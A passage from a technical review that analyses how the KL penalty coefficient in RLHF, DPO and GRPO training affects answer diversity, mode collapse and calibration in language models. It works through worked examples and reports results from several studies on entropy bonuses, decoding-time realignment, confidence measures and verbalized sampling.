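where $p(k)$ is the chance that a route through $k$ turns out to be correct. If both methods always work, $p$ is equal for both and the reference model's split survives. So the penalty preserves diversity if the reference model is capable and varied to begin with. If it uses coordinates once in a thousand attempts, the penalty holds the method at that rate. The theorem also allows any option to have a probability of exactly zero, so it doesn't guarantee that an abandoned method will return.

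Dymetman's explanation starts from the limits of the model. For any two policies, the difference in the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = (\mu' - \mu) - \beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}' - \mathrm{KL}\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the share of correct answers. Dropping one of two equally common correct answers adds log 2, or 0.69, to the KL divergence. At $\beta = 0.1$, this pays off only if it raises accuracy by at least 6.9 percentage points. At $\beta = 0.001$, a gain of 0.07 points is enough.

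An ideal policy doesn't need to make that trade, because it can remove the wrong answers and keep all the right ones. A real model may not be able to do this. Suppose the reference model uses each method half the time, and algebra is right 90% of the time and coordinates 70%. At a low $\beta$, the ideal policy removes the failures and uses the methods in the ratio 90 to 70, so coordinates keep a share of 44%. Suppose instead that the model can choose a method but can't predict when it will fail. Its best policy then favours algebra by a factor of $\exp(0.2/\beta)$. Coordinates keep 45% at $\beta = 1$, 12% at $\beta = 0.1$ and about one in 485 million at $\beta = 0.01$. Here a larger $\beta$ does preserve diversity, but it lowers accuracy, from 90% at $\beta = 0.01$ to 81% at $\beta = 1$.

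Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, reach a similar conclusion for whole strategies, which they define as groups of responses that training strengthens or weakens together. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by enough relative to $\beta$, nearly all the probability goes to the best one. Their theorem treats each strategy's reward as constant, in effect assuming that the model can't correct mistakes within a strategy. It also requires a gap, so it doesn't cover strategies that have equal rewards.

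Sinha and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to common answers receiving larger updates than rare ones. Suppose one correct answer starts at 30%, another at 10%, and a wrong one at 60%. The first correct answer is then three times as likely as the second. Under their log-odds equation, without a KL penalty, it becomes 11 times as likely when the model is right 95% of the time, and about 24 times as likely at 99%. The ideal policy would have kept the ratio at 3 to 1.

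With a KL penalty added to the same equation, the reward still increases the log-odds at a rate of about 0.009 at the 99% point, while the penalty reduces them at a rate of about $0.2\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is stronger, and the lead starts to shrink. At $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty is more than forty times weaker than the reward, so the lead keeps growing. The penalty would eventually outweigh the reward, but a real run would probably end first. So $\beta$ can affect diversity by changing how quickly the policy returns to its target, even where it doesn't change the target.

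| Explanation | Why variety falls | Main assumption | Effect of a larger $\beta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Chance favours one answer, and updates reinforce it | Updates use the raw reward, so they continue when every answer is right | Keeps the reference model's proportions |
| Dymetman | Narrowing is the easiest way to gain accuracy | The model can't remove errors without also dropping good answers | Raises the price of narrowing |
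| Sinha and colleagues | Common answers receive larger updates | The model can adjust each answer separately, and some answers are still wrong | Restores the proportions sooner |

GRPO fits the third row better than the first. It subtracts the group's mean reward, so when every answer in a group is correct, the reward produces no update. On prompts that the model has fully solved, GRPO therefore lacks the random drift that Wang and colleagues describe.

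All three explanations consider one prompt at a time, but a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning gave fewer distinct answers than the base model, even on questions they had not solved. The paper attributes this to the loss of diversity on solved questions spreading to unsolved ones. The KL penalty can do little to prevent this on prompts outside the training set, which may be why it helped Li and colleagues' model on Bird but not on mathematics.

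### Other divergences and other targets

Training code computes the ordinary KL penalty on responses that the policy has just written, so once the policy stops writing a certain kind of answer, nothing in the batch pushes the policy to write it again. This holds for both estimators in the *ARMOR* study, including the one that Shah and colleagues showed to act as a forward KL penalty at each token.

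Li and colleagues instead use responses that the reference model generated before training. They sample several answers to each prompt and separate out the prompts that the model nearly always solves. On these prompts, the policy minimises a divergence from the reference model, using one of the reference model's correct answers per prompt. On the rest, it trains for reward with no penalty. With forward KL, the divergence term amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, which rehearses problems it could already solve.

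The gains were clearest away from the training task. Forward KL raised Spider's pass@16 from 80.6% with the usual penalty to 85.7%, and average pass@k in mathematics from 48.5% to 61.0%. On Bird, the two penalties performed almost equally. The rehearsal may matter more than the direction of the divergence, since the method also changes which prompts the penalty applies to and whose answers it uses.

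The other successful penalty, Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares each distribution with the average of the two. It can never exceed log 2, which limits the penalty for dropping an answer, whereas forward KL can grow without limit. Pass@16 on Bird was 68.1% with a penalty weight of 0.01 and 72.4% with a weight of 0.2. When Li and colleagues applied rehearsal to every prompt, pass@16 rose to 76.6%, above the untrained model's 75.0%, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO's. They attribute this drop partly to prompts that the model had answered correctly only once in eight attempts, which gave it a single lucky answer to copy.

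Huang, Xu and Li are less optimistic about changing the divergence. In their long runs on Qwen and Phi models, GRPO collapsed late in training with either a KL or a Jensen-Shannon penalty. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B scored 43.3% with plain GRPO, 43.3% with KL and 40.0% with Jensen-Shannon. It scored 56.7% with their method, which gives the model several suggested approaches to each problem and penalises it when its correct answers under one approach gain probability faster than those under another. The suggestions alone brought little or no improvement, so the penalty for uneven gains seems to matter. But the test has only 30 problems, and the gain over GRPO is about four problems.

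The *ARMOR* method also brings back the reference model's answers, by adding one correct answer from it to each group of training responses. This stabilised training where the KL penalty had failed. ARMOR's reference model was the best checkpoint so far. Penalising distance from the original base model instead led to rapid deterioration.

A more direct approach is to train towards the filtered model (the reference model without its wrong answers). Forward KL can be used for this, but reverse KL can't, because it is infinite for any policy that gives a wrong answer nonzero probability. Suppose the filtered model gives two correct answers, 75% and 25% of the time. A policy that gives them 60% and 20% of the time, and is wrong the other 20%, has a forward KL of 0.22. A policy that gives the first answer 99.8% of the time, with the second correct answer and a wrong one at 0.1% each, has a forward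 KL of 1.17. Forward KL therefore favours the more varied policy, even though that policy is wrong far more often.

Kruszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained models with a family of divergences between these two extremes. Dymetman, a co-author, reports that settings closer to forward KL gave greater diversity, along a frontier that trades coverage of correct answers against precision. Developers can choose a point on this frontier based on how many answers they plan to sample.

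### Why entropy bonuses often fail

An entropy bonus rewards all variety in a policy's responses, whether useful or not, and most possible responses are nonsense. Xiao and colleagues trained models with a full entropy bonus and no pull towards the reference model, and those models wrote badly. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary entropy bonuses bring language models no notable gains because the space of possible responses is so large.

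Even when every option is sensible, an entropy bonus may reward the wrong kind of variety. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy with the highest possible entropy would spread probability evenly over all 42 paths and so reach the first goal 83% of the time. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both goals early on but ended up choosing the first nearly every time. When the reward for each goal was divided by how often the policy reached it, the policy kept reaching both.

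The same correction also worked in language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose tasks have complete lists of valid answers. GRPO with a KL penalty found 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers in the three domains, while the corrected version found 44%, 90% and 61%. Training with a KL penalty can therefore still miss many valid answers, though these runs don't show how many GRPO would have found with a larger $\beta$.

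Entropy per token is a poor guide to whether a method is working, because it can stay high throughout a proof even if the model uses the same proof every time. Lu and colleagues trained on a mixture of prompt templates, each with its own reward for following the format. Their model learned to lay out its reasoning in several ways and trained stably for longer, yet its token-level entropy was not consistently higher than DAPO's.

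### Imitating a different beta at decoding time

If a trained model's output distribution is too sharp, a developer may not have to retrain it. Decoding-time realignment mixes the model's log-probabilities with the reference model's to approximate training at another $\beta$.

Let $\pi_\beta$ be the ideal policy for the coefficient used in training. As in the derivation of DPO, the reward is then $r(y) = \beta\big(\log\pi_\beta(y) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ plus a constant. Putting that into the formula for the ideal policy with a new coefficient $\beta'$ yields

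$$\log\pi_{\beta'}(y) = (1-w)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + w\log\pi_\beta(y) + \text{constant}, \qquad w = \frac{\beta}{\beta'}$$

A weight of 1 gives the trained model, and a weight of 0 gives the reference model. Weights between 0 and 1 approximate training with a larger KL coefficient, and weights above 1 approximate training with a smaller one. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two responses that are equally likely under the reference model. Training at $\beta = 0.1$ ideally makes the odds in favor of that response about a million to one. A weight of 0.1 reduces the odds to 4 to 1, the same as training at $\beta = 1$.

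A sequence-level temperature of 10 would give the same odds in this example, but it would also make garbled text far more likely. Mixing avoids this because the two weights on the reference model's log-probability add up to one, so equally rewarded responses keep their reference proportions.

In practice, developers mix the probabilities one token at a time, which is only an approximation. The exact mixture would multiply the weight of each next token $t$ by

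$$\sum_e \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e\mid t)^{1-w}\,\pi_\beta(e\mid t)^{w}$$

where $e$ runs over the possible endings. For weights between 0 and 1, this sum is 1 if the two models agree about the endings and smaller if they don't. Token-by-token mixing leaves it out and so gives too much weight to tokens after which the models disagree. If the reference model splits an ending 50/50 and the trained model always picks one version, the sum at $w = 0.5$ is 0.71. Generation also costs more, since both models have to run.

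The derivation assumes that training reached the ideal policy. Suppose two equally good answers were equally likely before training, and training overshot to 99/1. A weight of 0.1 corrects much of this, bringing the split back to 61/39, but ideal training would have given 50/50 at any $\beta$. If the mixture is exact, any difference between it and a model trained at $\beta'$ must therefore come from the training process.

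### A sweep that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary $\beta$ and hold fixed everything that usually changes with it. The reward would be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that a given $\beta$ keeps the same weight relative to the reward throughout the run. The prompts would come from tasks with known lists of valid answers, so that researchers could count how many of them the model still produces after training.

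They would also have to group the prompts by difficulty, because an average over all prompts would mix cases that need different values of $\beta$. Dymetman calculates that a target of 90% correct requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the reference model is already right 90% of the time, it meets the target without further training.

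To test this, researchers would need to train models at each $\beta$ with several learning rates and random seeds, using a penalty whose gradient is correct, until the KL divergence levelled off. They would then compare policies equally far from the reference model as well as policies with the same nominal $\beta$. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares two algorithms in a similar way, plotting the reward each achieves against its KL divergence over a range of coefficients. A diversity study would also report the number of distinct correct answers, pass@1 and pass@k at each point.

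The competing explanations predict different results. If training reaches the ideal policy, the proportions among correct answers should be the same at every $\beta$. If chance causes the loss of diversity, the surviving answer should differ from seed to seed, and smaller learning rates or larger groups of samples should reduce the loss. If the larger updates to common answers cause it, the answer that was most common at the start should usually survive, and longer training at a moderate $\beta$ should bring the others back. If the model can't represent its target, diversity should stay low at a small $\beta$ even with slow training and many samples, but a larger model should preserve more of it.

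## Does sharpening make models overconfident?

On questions with right answers, a sharp policy is a problem if the model is more certain than its accuracy justifies. Researchers can measure that certainty by the probability the model gives its answer, the confidence it states in words, or its behavior when it lacks the answer, such as hedging or declining to respond. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns that these measures are not interchangeable.

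The KL coefficient most directly affects the probability a model gives its answer. Suppose a reference model gives option A 70% and option B 30%, and its preferred option is right 70% of the time on questions like this. If the reward for A is 0.2 higher than for B, the ideal policy gives A about 95% at $\beta = 0.1$ and almost 100% at $\beta = 0.01$. The model still picks A, so its accuracy stays at 70% while its confidence rises.

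A low $\beta$ concentrates the policy's probability on fewer responses, but those responses can still express doubt. A very sharp policy could write "I'm about 60% sure" every time. Whether a low $\beta$ makes the model state more or less confidence, or decline to answer more or less often, depends on whether the reward is higher for modest or assured responses.

### An early repair with a single temperature

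OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 documented how RLHF affects calibration, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. They say base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions until instruction tuning and RLHF make their calibration worse. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. Because this compares two different models, it can't show how post-training affected the calibration of either.

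Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless gave very poorly calibrated answer probabilities. Applying a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. With two answer options, that temperature lowers a probability of 89% to 70%, and 99.6% to 90%. High temperatures make ordinary generated text incoherent, but this doesn't matter here because researchers only compare the probabilities of the given options.

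Temperature scaling adds no information about which answers are right. If it repairs calibration, training probably inflated the model's confidence without destroying the information the model already had. The ideal policy behaves this way when the reward rises linearly with the reference model's log-probability, and the sharpening exponent here would be about 2.5.

A low ECE after the correction doesn't prove that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, though. A model that was equally confident in every answer could also reach an ECE of zero, if the temperature happened to lower its confidence to its average accuracy. But that model would need a different temperature for each evaluation where its accuracy differed, so a single temperature that works across evaluations is stronger evidence. A direct test is AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than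 a wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence doesn't help tell them apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't undo. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) later found a single temperature too crude, because RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, they predict a separate temperature for every token and report improvements of 10–50% over earlier calibration methods on three benchmarks.

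### From preference collapse to multiple-choice answers

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that preference collapse carries over from the training pairs to unseen pairs, and then to the options in a multiple-choice question. As a result, the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is right.

To work out when calibration can be restored, they define a target model, which is the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. Models less accurate than the target are in the "calibratable" regime, where training can remove the calibration error without any loss of accuracy. More accurate models are in the "non-calibratable" regime, where some error must remain. They also prove that for any accuracy $a$ there is a model with

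$$\mathrm{ECE} \le 2\,|a^* - a|$$

where $a^*$ is the target's accuracy. If the target is right 60% of the time, for example, some model that is right 55% of the time has an ECE of at most 10 points.

The non-calibratable regime follows almost directly from the definition, because a model more accurate than the target would itself be the target if it had no calibration error. But a model that is right 83% of the time could match its confidence to its accuracy by giving its chosen option a probability of 83% on every question. Any real threshold must therefore come from what a particular network and training method can achieve, not from mathematics alone. Xiao and colleagues leave the threshold's value as an open problem.

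Their main remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the aligned model further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets. It uses the ordinary next-token prediction loss on the letter of the right answer. Adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference, so they report results without it.

A second version, RCFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. This raises accuracy so much that the model becomes what the paper calls "non-calibratable", so RCFT does use the penalty. In each round, RCFT groups the questions by the model's confidence, measures accuracy within each group, and trains the model's confidence towards that accuracy.

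The table shows ECE in percentage points on 2,000 new questions from the same three datasets, and accuracy in brackets.

| Model | After alignment | One temperature | CFT | RCFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 19.5 (62%) | 11.3 (62%) | 2.4 (64%) | 9.0 (83%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 (43%) | 6.0 (43%) | 3.8 (45%) | 4.7 (60%) |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 (62%) | 6.7 (62%) | 5.4 (66%) | 9.9 (85%) |
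| Mistral-7B | 20.1 (63%) | 8.0 (63%) | 6.5 (65%) | 9.8 (83%) |

CFT reduced ECE from 14.22–20.10 points to 2.39–6.51, and accuracy rose slightly. On general requests, judges rated the models about as highly as before. However, a single temperature achieved almost three-quarters of CFT's average reduction in ECE. On ARC-Challenge, a science test outside the training datasets, the temperature did slightly better than CFT for Llama and Vicuna but much worse for Olmo and Mistral.

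These results show that the remedy reduces overconfidence, but they are weak evidence for the proposed cause, because training on right answers with next-token loss should reduce overconfidence whatever its cause. In the main experiments, Xiao and colleagues neither vary $\beta$ nor test whether the models with the strongest preference collapse are also the most overconfident. They do plot ECE for the Llama lineage before and after each training stage, which can show the stage at which calibration worsened but not why. Vicuna also fits the explanation poorly. Xiao and colleagues list it as an RLHF model, but its developers' model card describes only supervised fine-tuning, so its ECE of 14 points probably arose without any preference training.

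### Confidence after each training stage

Comparing models from the same lineage helps separate the effect of DPO from that of supervised fine-tuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared a base Mistral-7B with a fine-tuned version and a version also trained with DPO. The study counted answers with the same meaning as one, and found that the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated.

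It explains the difference by whether the loss is "proper", meaning that the model minimises it by giving each outcome its true probability. Next-token prediction is a proper loss, so if 70% of the training texts give one answer and 30% give another, the ideal policy reproduces that split. But if 70% of raters prefer the first answer and the reference model gives both answers equal probability, DPO's ideal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the first answer 99.98% of the time.

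In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the Tülu 3 lineage at every stage on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if that mean was at least 95%. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Stage | Confident errors | Entropy of the first token | Accuracy of answers with at least 95% confidence |
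| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 63 | 3.63 | 96% |
| SFT | 258 | 2.82 | 92% |
| DPO | 621 | 2.15 | 88% |
| RLVR | 852 | 1.94 | 87% |

Confident errors increased almost fourteenfold from the base model to the final one, mostly because the share of answers given confidently rose from 7% to 28%. Confident answers also became less accurate, but this change was much smaller. The final model was right on 87% of the answers to which it assigned at least 95% probability. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for nearly half of the fall in accuracy among confident answers, even though next-token prediction is a proper loss. A proper loss only guarantees calibration on data like the training data, and these questions may not resemble demonstrations written in a confident style.

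Some of the overconfidence comes from the chat format used to present the question. In a separate comparison, the base version of LLaMA-3-8B made 18 confident errors, while the instruction-tuned version made 637 with its chat format and 108 without it. For Qwen3-8B the three figures were 92, 924 and 378, and for Mistral-7B they were 63, 1,630 and 864. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights explain most of the increase. Their figures narrowly support this for Mistral, but for the other two models, removing the chat format eliminated most of the increase.

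### Measuring calibration at different values of beta

Slocum and colleagues found that a higher entropy weight improved calibration, but they kept $\beta$ fixed. Huang and colleagues varied $\beta$, training Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one epoch.

| Model | ECE, in points | Confident errors | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before DPO | 35.7 | 1,615 | 47.8% |
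| DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 37.0 | 1,595 | 47.4% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 37.7 | 1,630 | 47.2% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.05$ | 38.9 | 1,701 | 46.8% |

Calibration worsened as $\beta$ fell, as the theory predicts, but only slightly. Cutting $\beta$ to a quarter added 1.9 points of ECE, and the fall in accuracy probably accounts for about 0.6 of those. The model was already badly overconfident before this training. Such a short run would also have stopped far from the ideal policy, so it can't show how large the effect would be at convergence.

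Longer training made calibration worse, with ECE reaching 41.0 points after ten epochs. It is unclear how much of that error arose after the first epoch, because Huang and colleagues report ECEs of both 28.2 and 37.7 for what seems to be the same one-epoch model.

Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on $\beta\Delta$, which is lower on prompts where the reference model is uncertain. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, it stops contributing to training. After ten epochs, the model with the ceiling had an ECE of 36.3 points and 1,480 confident errors, against 41.0 points and 2,137 errors for plain DPO. With the ceiling, ECE was also about 36.2 points after one epoch at all three values of $\beta$. They take this to mean that the method doesn't depend on $\beta$, but their formula implies that the same ceiling allows a larger $\Delta$ when $\beta$ is smaller. A ceiling of 3 allows $\Delta$ to reach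 15 nats at $\beta = 0.2$ and 60 at $\beta = 0.05$.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), an older sweep over higher values of $\beta$, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 and with several divergences in place of reverse KL. ECE rose during training, but it rose less with a larger $\beta$. This ECE measures calibration in predicting which of two responses raters preferred, so it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident about facts.

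The same paper proves that the increase in ECE from one policy to another is at most the average over prompts of

$$2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence between the two policies. This seems to guarantee that a strong KL penalty protects calibration. But ECE can never exceed 1, and the bound reaches 1 when the divergence is only 0.125 nats. In Kruzhilov's DPO runs, the policy at $\beta = 0.04$ had moved about that far per token, and much further over a whole response. The bound is only informative for policies that have barely changed.

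Together, the sweeps support the claim that a lower $\beta$ makes calibration worse, but they don't show that a low $\beta$ is the main reason aligned models are overconfident.

### Overconfidence after training on right and wrong answers

RLVR rewards correct answers, but this may not improve calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested several existing models on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, and all of them had an ECE above 30 points. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics, and its average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%.

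The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, using either the model's token probabilities or its stated confidence.

| Training | Confidence from | Accuracy | ECE, in points | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before GRPO | Token probabilities | 49.0% | 31.1 | 0.80 |
| After GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 24.8 | 0.75 |
| Before GRPO | Stated confidence | 46.4% | 43.5 | 0.61 |
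| After GRPO | Stated confidence | 57.4% | 37.2 | 0.53 |

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, ECE fell after RLVR by both measures of confidence because accuracy rose so much. They still say that RLVR degrades calibration, based on positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. PCE based on token probabilities rose from 31.2 to 36.2 points. By their formula, PCE is one part of ECE, so it can't exceed it, but the PCE they report after training is well above the ECE of 24.8. They may have averaged over the overconfident answers alone, in which case PCE could rise even if fewer answers were overconfident.

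The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm, because it means the model's stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. After GRPO, it was barely better than chance. Adjusting the temperature can't repair that kind of damage, as Kadavath and colleagues had feared.

If a policy is trained only to be correct, with no entropy bonus, any mixture of correct responses scores as well as a single one. Ma and colleagues explain the overconfidence by arguing that the best such policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. Although that policy is only one of the best, training may still settle on one response, for the reasons that Sinha and colleagues and others give. The harm comes when the model is just as certain of a wrong response to a similar problem, since being certain of a correct response isn't overconfidence in itself.

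They also argue that improving an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with improving its calibration. Right answers tend to have higher confidence, so making them more likely also raises average confidence, and lowering confidence makes them less likely. The calculation for improving calibration treats accuracy as fixed, although a gain in accuracy would itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

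Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), has the model write its reasoning and answer, then a number for its confidence. It avoids the conflict by using the correctness reward to train only the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward to train only the confidence. The confidence reward is highest when the stated number equals a weighted average of the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of sampled answers to the problem that were right. If five of eight samples are right and the two are weighted equally, the target is 81% for a right answer and 31% for a wrong one.

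DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 12.8 points. An earlier method that added a calibration term to a single shared reward had a similar ECE, 13.9, but only 56.5% accuracy. DCPO improves the model's stated confidence, but it rewards answers the same way GRPO does, so nothing in the method stops the policy from concentrating on one answer.

Training a model's stated confidence also has limits. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that even before reinforcement learning, models mostly state a few high values, with confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Calibration rewards lowered ECE, but the stated values stayed clustered. The model could match its average confidence to its average accuracy by switching among those few values, without learning to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

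*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) measures a model's confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of sampling a number. Its method, CREDO, trains that probability directly on whether the answer was right. The paper reports that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration among the methods it compared in mathematics and programming.

### Confident wording and guessing

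For confidence expressed in words, the reward can matter more than $\beta$. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) scored different phrasings with a public reward model from OpenAssistant. Plain statements averaged 4.03, those with phrases of certainty 0.82, and those with phrases of doubt −1.86. If a plain answer and a doubtful one were equally likely under the reference model, this gap would make the plain one about 360 times as likely after training at $\beta = 1$, and about 10²⁵ times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. Raising $\beta$ to any usual value would therefore not restore the doubtful phrasing.

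When the same study raised the sampling temperature to its maximum, models were still more likely to use phrases of certainty than of doubt. Adjusting the temperature can therefore correct answer probabilities while leaving the wording overconfident. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) also identifies the reward model as a possible cause of overconfidence, and proposes fixing either that model or its scores during RLHF.

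Guessing similarly depends on the reward. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Kalai and colleagues' argument that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing right, and can choose whether to guess but can't tell which guesses are right. With no penalty for errors, the average reward for guessing is 0.05 higher than for abstaining. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of guessing by 1.6 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 10²¹ at $\beta = 0.001$. If each wrong answer scores −1 instead, the average reward for guessing is 0.9 lower than for abstaining, and at $\beta = 0.001$ the model would almost never guess.

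Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed on, out of those it could not answer correctly. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", November 2026). It was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon ("Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...", October 2026).

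These rates can't be used to rank the models by $\beta$, because a low coefficient can produce constant guessing or constant abstention, depending on how the developer rewards errors and admissions of ignorance. The models also differ in their data, their training stages and how much reasoning they did in the tests. The rates don't measure calibration either, since a model may guess while giving its answer a low probability.

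The rates also don't account for how much each model knows. A model that knows 80 of 100 answers and guesses on half of the rest gives 10 wrong answers, while one that knows 40 and guesses on a fifth of the rest gives 12. To connect guessing to $\beta$, a developer would have to train copies of one model with the same rewards and different coefficients. Outsiders can't compare the calibration of most leading models from published figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

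## Is the lost variety gone from the model or only hidden?

An aligned model that tells the same coffee joke every time may have lost its other jokes in training, or it may still have them but not produce them for that request. Users can recover hidden jokes with a different prompt or sampling method, but developers have to change the training objective or the data to restore jokes that training erased.

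Even a joke that the aligned model almost never produces keeps some tiny probability, so the lost variety counts as hidden rather than gone only if some practical procedure makes the model produce the base model's range of good answers in roughly the same proportions.

### Fewer choices at each token

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many ways of continuing a model has at each step. They call this the branching factor:

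$$B(x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $N$ is the length of the response in tokens and $H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)$ is the entropy of the whole response. The result is the effective number of options for an average token.

One study compared base and aligned Llama models on tasks such as exam questions, news and stories, sampling 50 responses per prompt. Alignment cut the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, by a factor of two to five overall. In the first few tokens the reduction could be tenfold, from about 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 allows about 249,000 openings, while 1.2 allows between two and three.

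A low branching factor doesn't necessarily mean few ideas, because it counts token choices. At a constant branching factor of 1.2, a 200-token response could still take about $7\times10^{15}$ forms, though most might be rewordings of one another. The early tokens matter more, since they can settle who a story is about and what happens in it.

Yang and colleagues suspect that alignment mostly steers a model toward a narrow range of continuations that the base model could already produce. To test this, they had the base version of Llama-3-70B generate text, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a word whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability. Most of the supplied words came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped, so a short opening in the style of an aligned model was enough to narrow what followed.

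The procedure used the aligned model where the base model was uncertain, which may account for some of the drop. The result shows that a base model can produce text with little variety, but it doesn't show that an aligned model can still produce varied text.

In another experiment, they replaced the start of a response with random tokens. The branching factor jumped in both base and aligned models, then fell again as the models continued. Aligned models can therefore still spread probability over many possible next tokens, although few users want the variety that follows random text.

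### What a higher temperature can reach

A choice between two tokens at 95% and 5% has a branching factor of about 1.2. Suppose both tokens are sensible, and the vocabulary also has 100,000 unsuitable tokens with a probability of one in a billion each. Raising the sampling temperature then has this effect:

| Sampling temperature | Usual token | Good alternative | All unsuitable tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
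| 1 | 95% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| 2 | 22% | 5% | 73% |

A moderate increase in temperature doubles the good alternative's share but also makes about one token in thirty unsuitable. At a temperature of 2, the alternative's share falls back to 5% and the text is mostly nonsense. Samplers that discard very unlikely tokens avoid the nonsense, and one of these would raise the alternative's share to 19% at the same temperature. But they can't recover a good token that training has made as unlikely as the bad ones.

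The low branching factor also helps explain why sampling settings often have little effect on aligned models. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6 with unlikely tokens removed, and at a temperature of 1 with every token allowed. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the base Llama-3-70B, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for the aligned version. The aligned 8-billion-parameter model had a larger drop than the aligned 70B model, from 63.0% to 50.5%.

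### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues attribute mode collapse to raters' preference for familiar text and propose a prompting method, verbalized sampling, to counter it. The user asks the model for five responses and has it state a probability for each. The user can request samples from the full distribution or from its tails, for instance only responses with a probability below 0.10.

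Their argument starts from a fully collapsed model, which always gives its most likely response to a prompt. It tells the same joke every time it is asked for one. If it is asked for five, it lists different jokes, because a list that repeats one joke five times is unlikely text. If the prompt also asks for each joke's probability, they argue, the most likely response will approximate the distribution of jokes that the model learned in pretraining.

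The tests of verbalized sampling covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts per task and 30 responses per prompt. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Verbalized sampling made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as those from direct prompting, which asks for one response at a time, and the gains were larger for more capable models. For poems by Tülu 3 70B after DPO, direct prompting kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity score and verbalized sampling kept 66.8%.

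Some of this gain could come from the list format alone. If a model wrote the same list of five jokes in all six calls, each of the 30 jokes would have five exact copies among the other 29. The average distance between jokes would still be 83% of the average distance within the list, whereas it would be zero if the model wrote one joke 30 times.

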